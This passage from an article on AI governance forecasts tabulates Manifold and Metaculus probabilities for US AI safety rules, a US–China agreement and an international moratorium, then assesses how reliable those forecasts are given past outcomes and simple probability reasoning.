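| Safety requirement in a statute or executive order | End of 2026 | 26% | May 2026 | Manifold |
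| The same | End of 2026 | 21% | July 2026 | Metaculus |
| US–China agreement to limit frontier AI | Before 2029 | 9% | June 2026 | Metaculus |
| US and China in an AI treaty | By 2030 | 16% | August 2025 | Metaculus |
| Enforced international moratorium | End of 2033 | 23% | March 2026 | Manifold |

### How far to trust the forecasts

Earlier forecasts of this kind were right. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* asked whether Congress would pass binding rules on AI systems or their development before 2026. The crowd's last forecast was 1%, and no such law passed. In January 2025, four forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* put the chance at 5%. In December 2024, Metaculus users saw a 1% chance that the United States and China would join an AI treaty by the start of 2025,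 and they did not. A Metaculus question on whether the United States would restrict compute before 2026 also resolved "no".

These successes were easy. Both 1% forecasts were the last before a deadline, when hardly any time remained for a surprise. There are also only three separate events here, since two of the questions concern the same one. If each had really had a 20% chance, the probability that none would happen is

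0.8^3 ≈ 0.51

so the record cannot distinguish good forecasters from people who always answer no.

The forecasts for 2026 were much higher, and most of the year has passed without the event. Suppose that Metaculus's 21% on 26 July was correct and that the chance was spread evenly over the 158 days left in the year. With 26 days left on 5 December, it would be

1 − 0.79^(26/158) ≈ 0.04

Congress does much of its work in December, which would make the true figure higher. But the AI provisions proposed for the defense bill put no duty on developers, so an executive order seems the more likely route. The forecasts and the record of stalled bills both suggest that a federal law is unlikely.

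They fit less well on treaties. The Metaculus forecast for 2030 fell only from 20% in December 2024 to 16% in August 2025, but even 16% looks high compared with the history of other treaties. About three years remain, and environmental agreements have on average taken longer than that just to enter into force after adoption. But a deal between two governments can be much quicker, and a treaty that only "monitors" development could require little. Forecasters may also have allowed for an accident that changes both governments' minds. That forecast predates the break-ins of 2026 and the September agreement to hold talks, so it may now be too low.

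The moratorium figure is the least trustworthy. Nine people had traded in that play-money market, and its probability for a strict, enforced halt was more than twice what Metaculus users gave for a US–China limit of any kind. The later deadline explains some of the difference, but the rest is plausible only if governments that have not yet defined what counts as an incident for their hotline will accept inspectors in their data centres within seven years.
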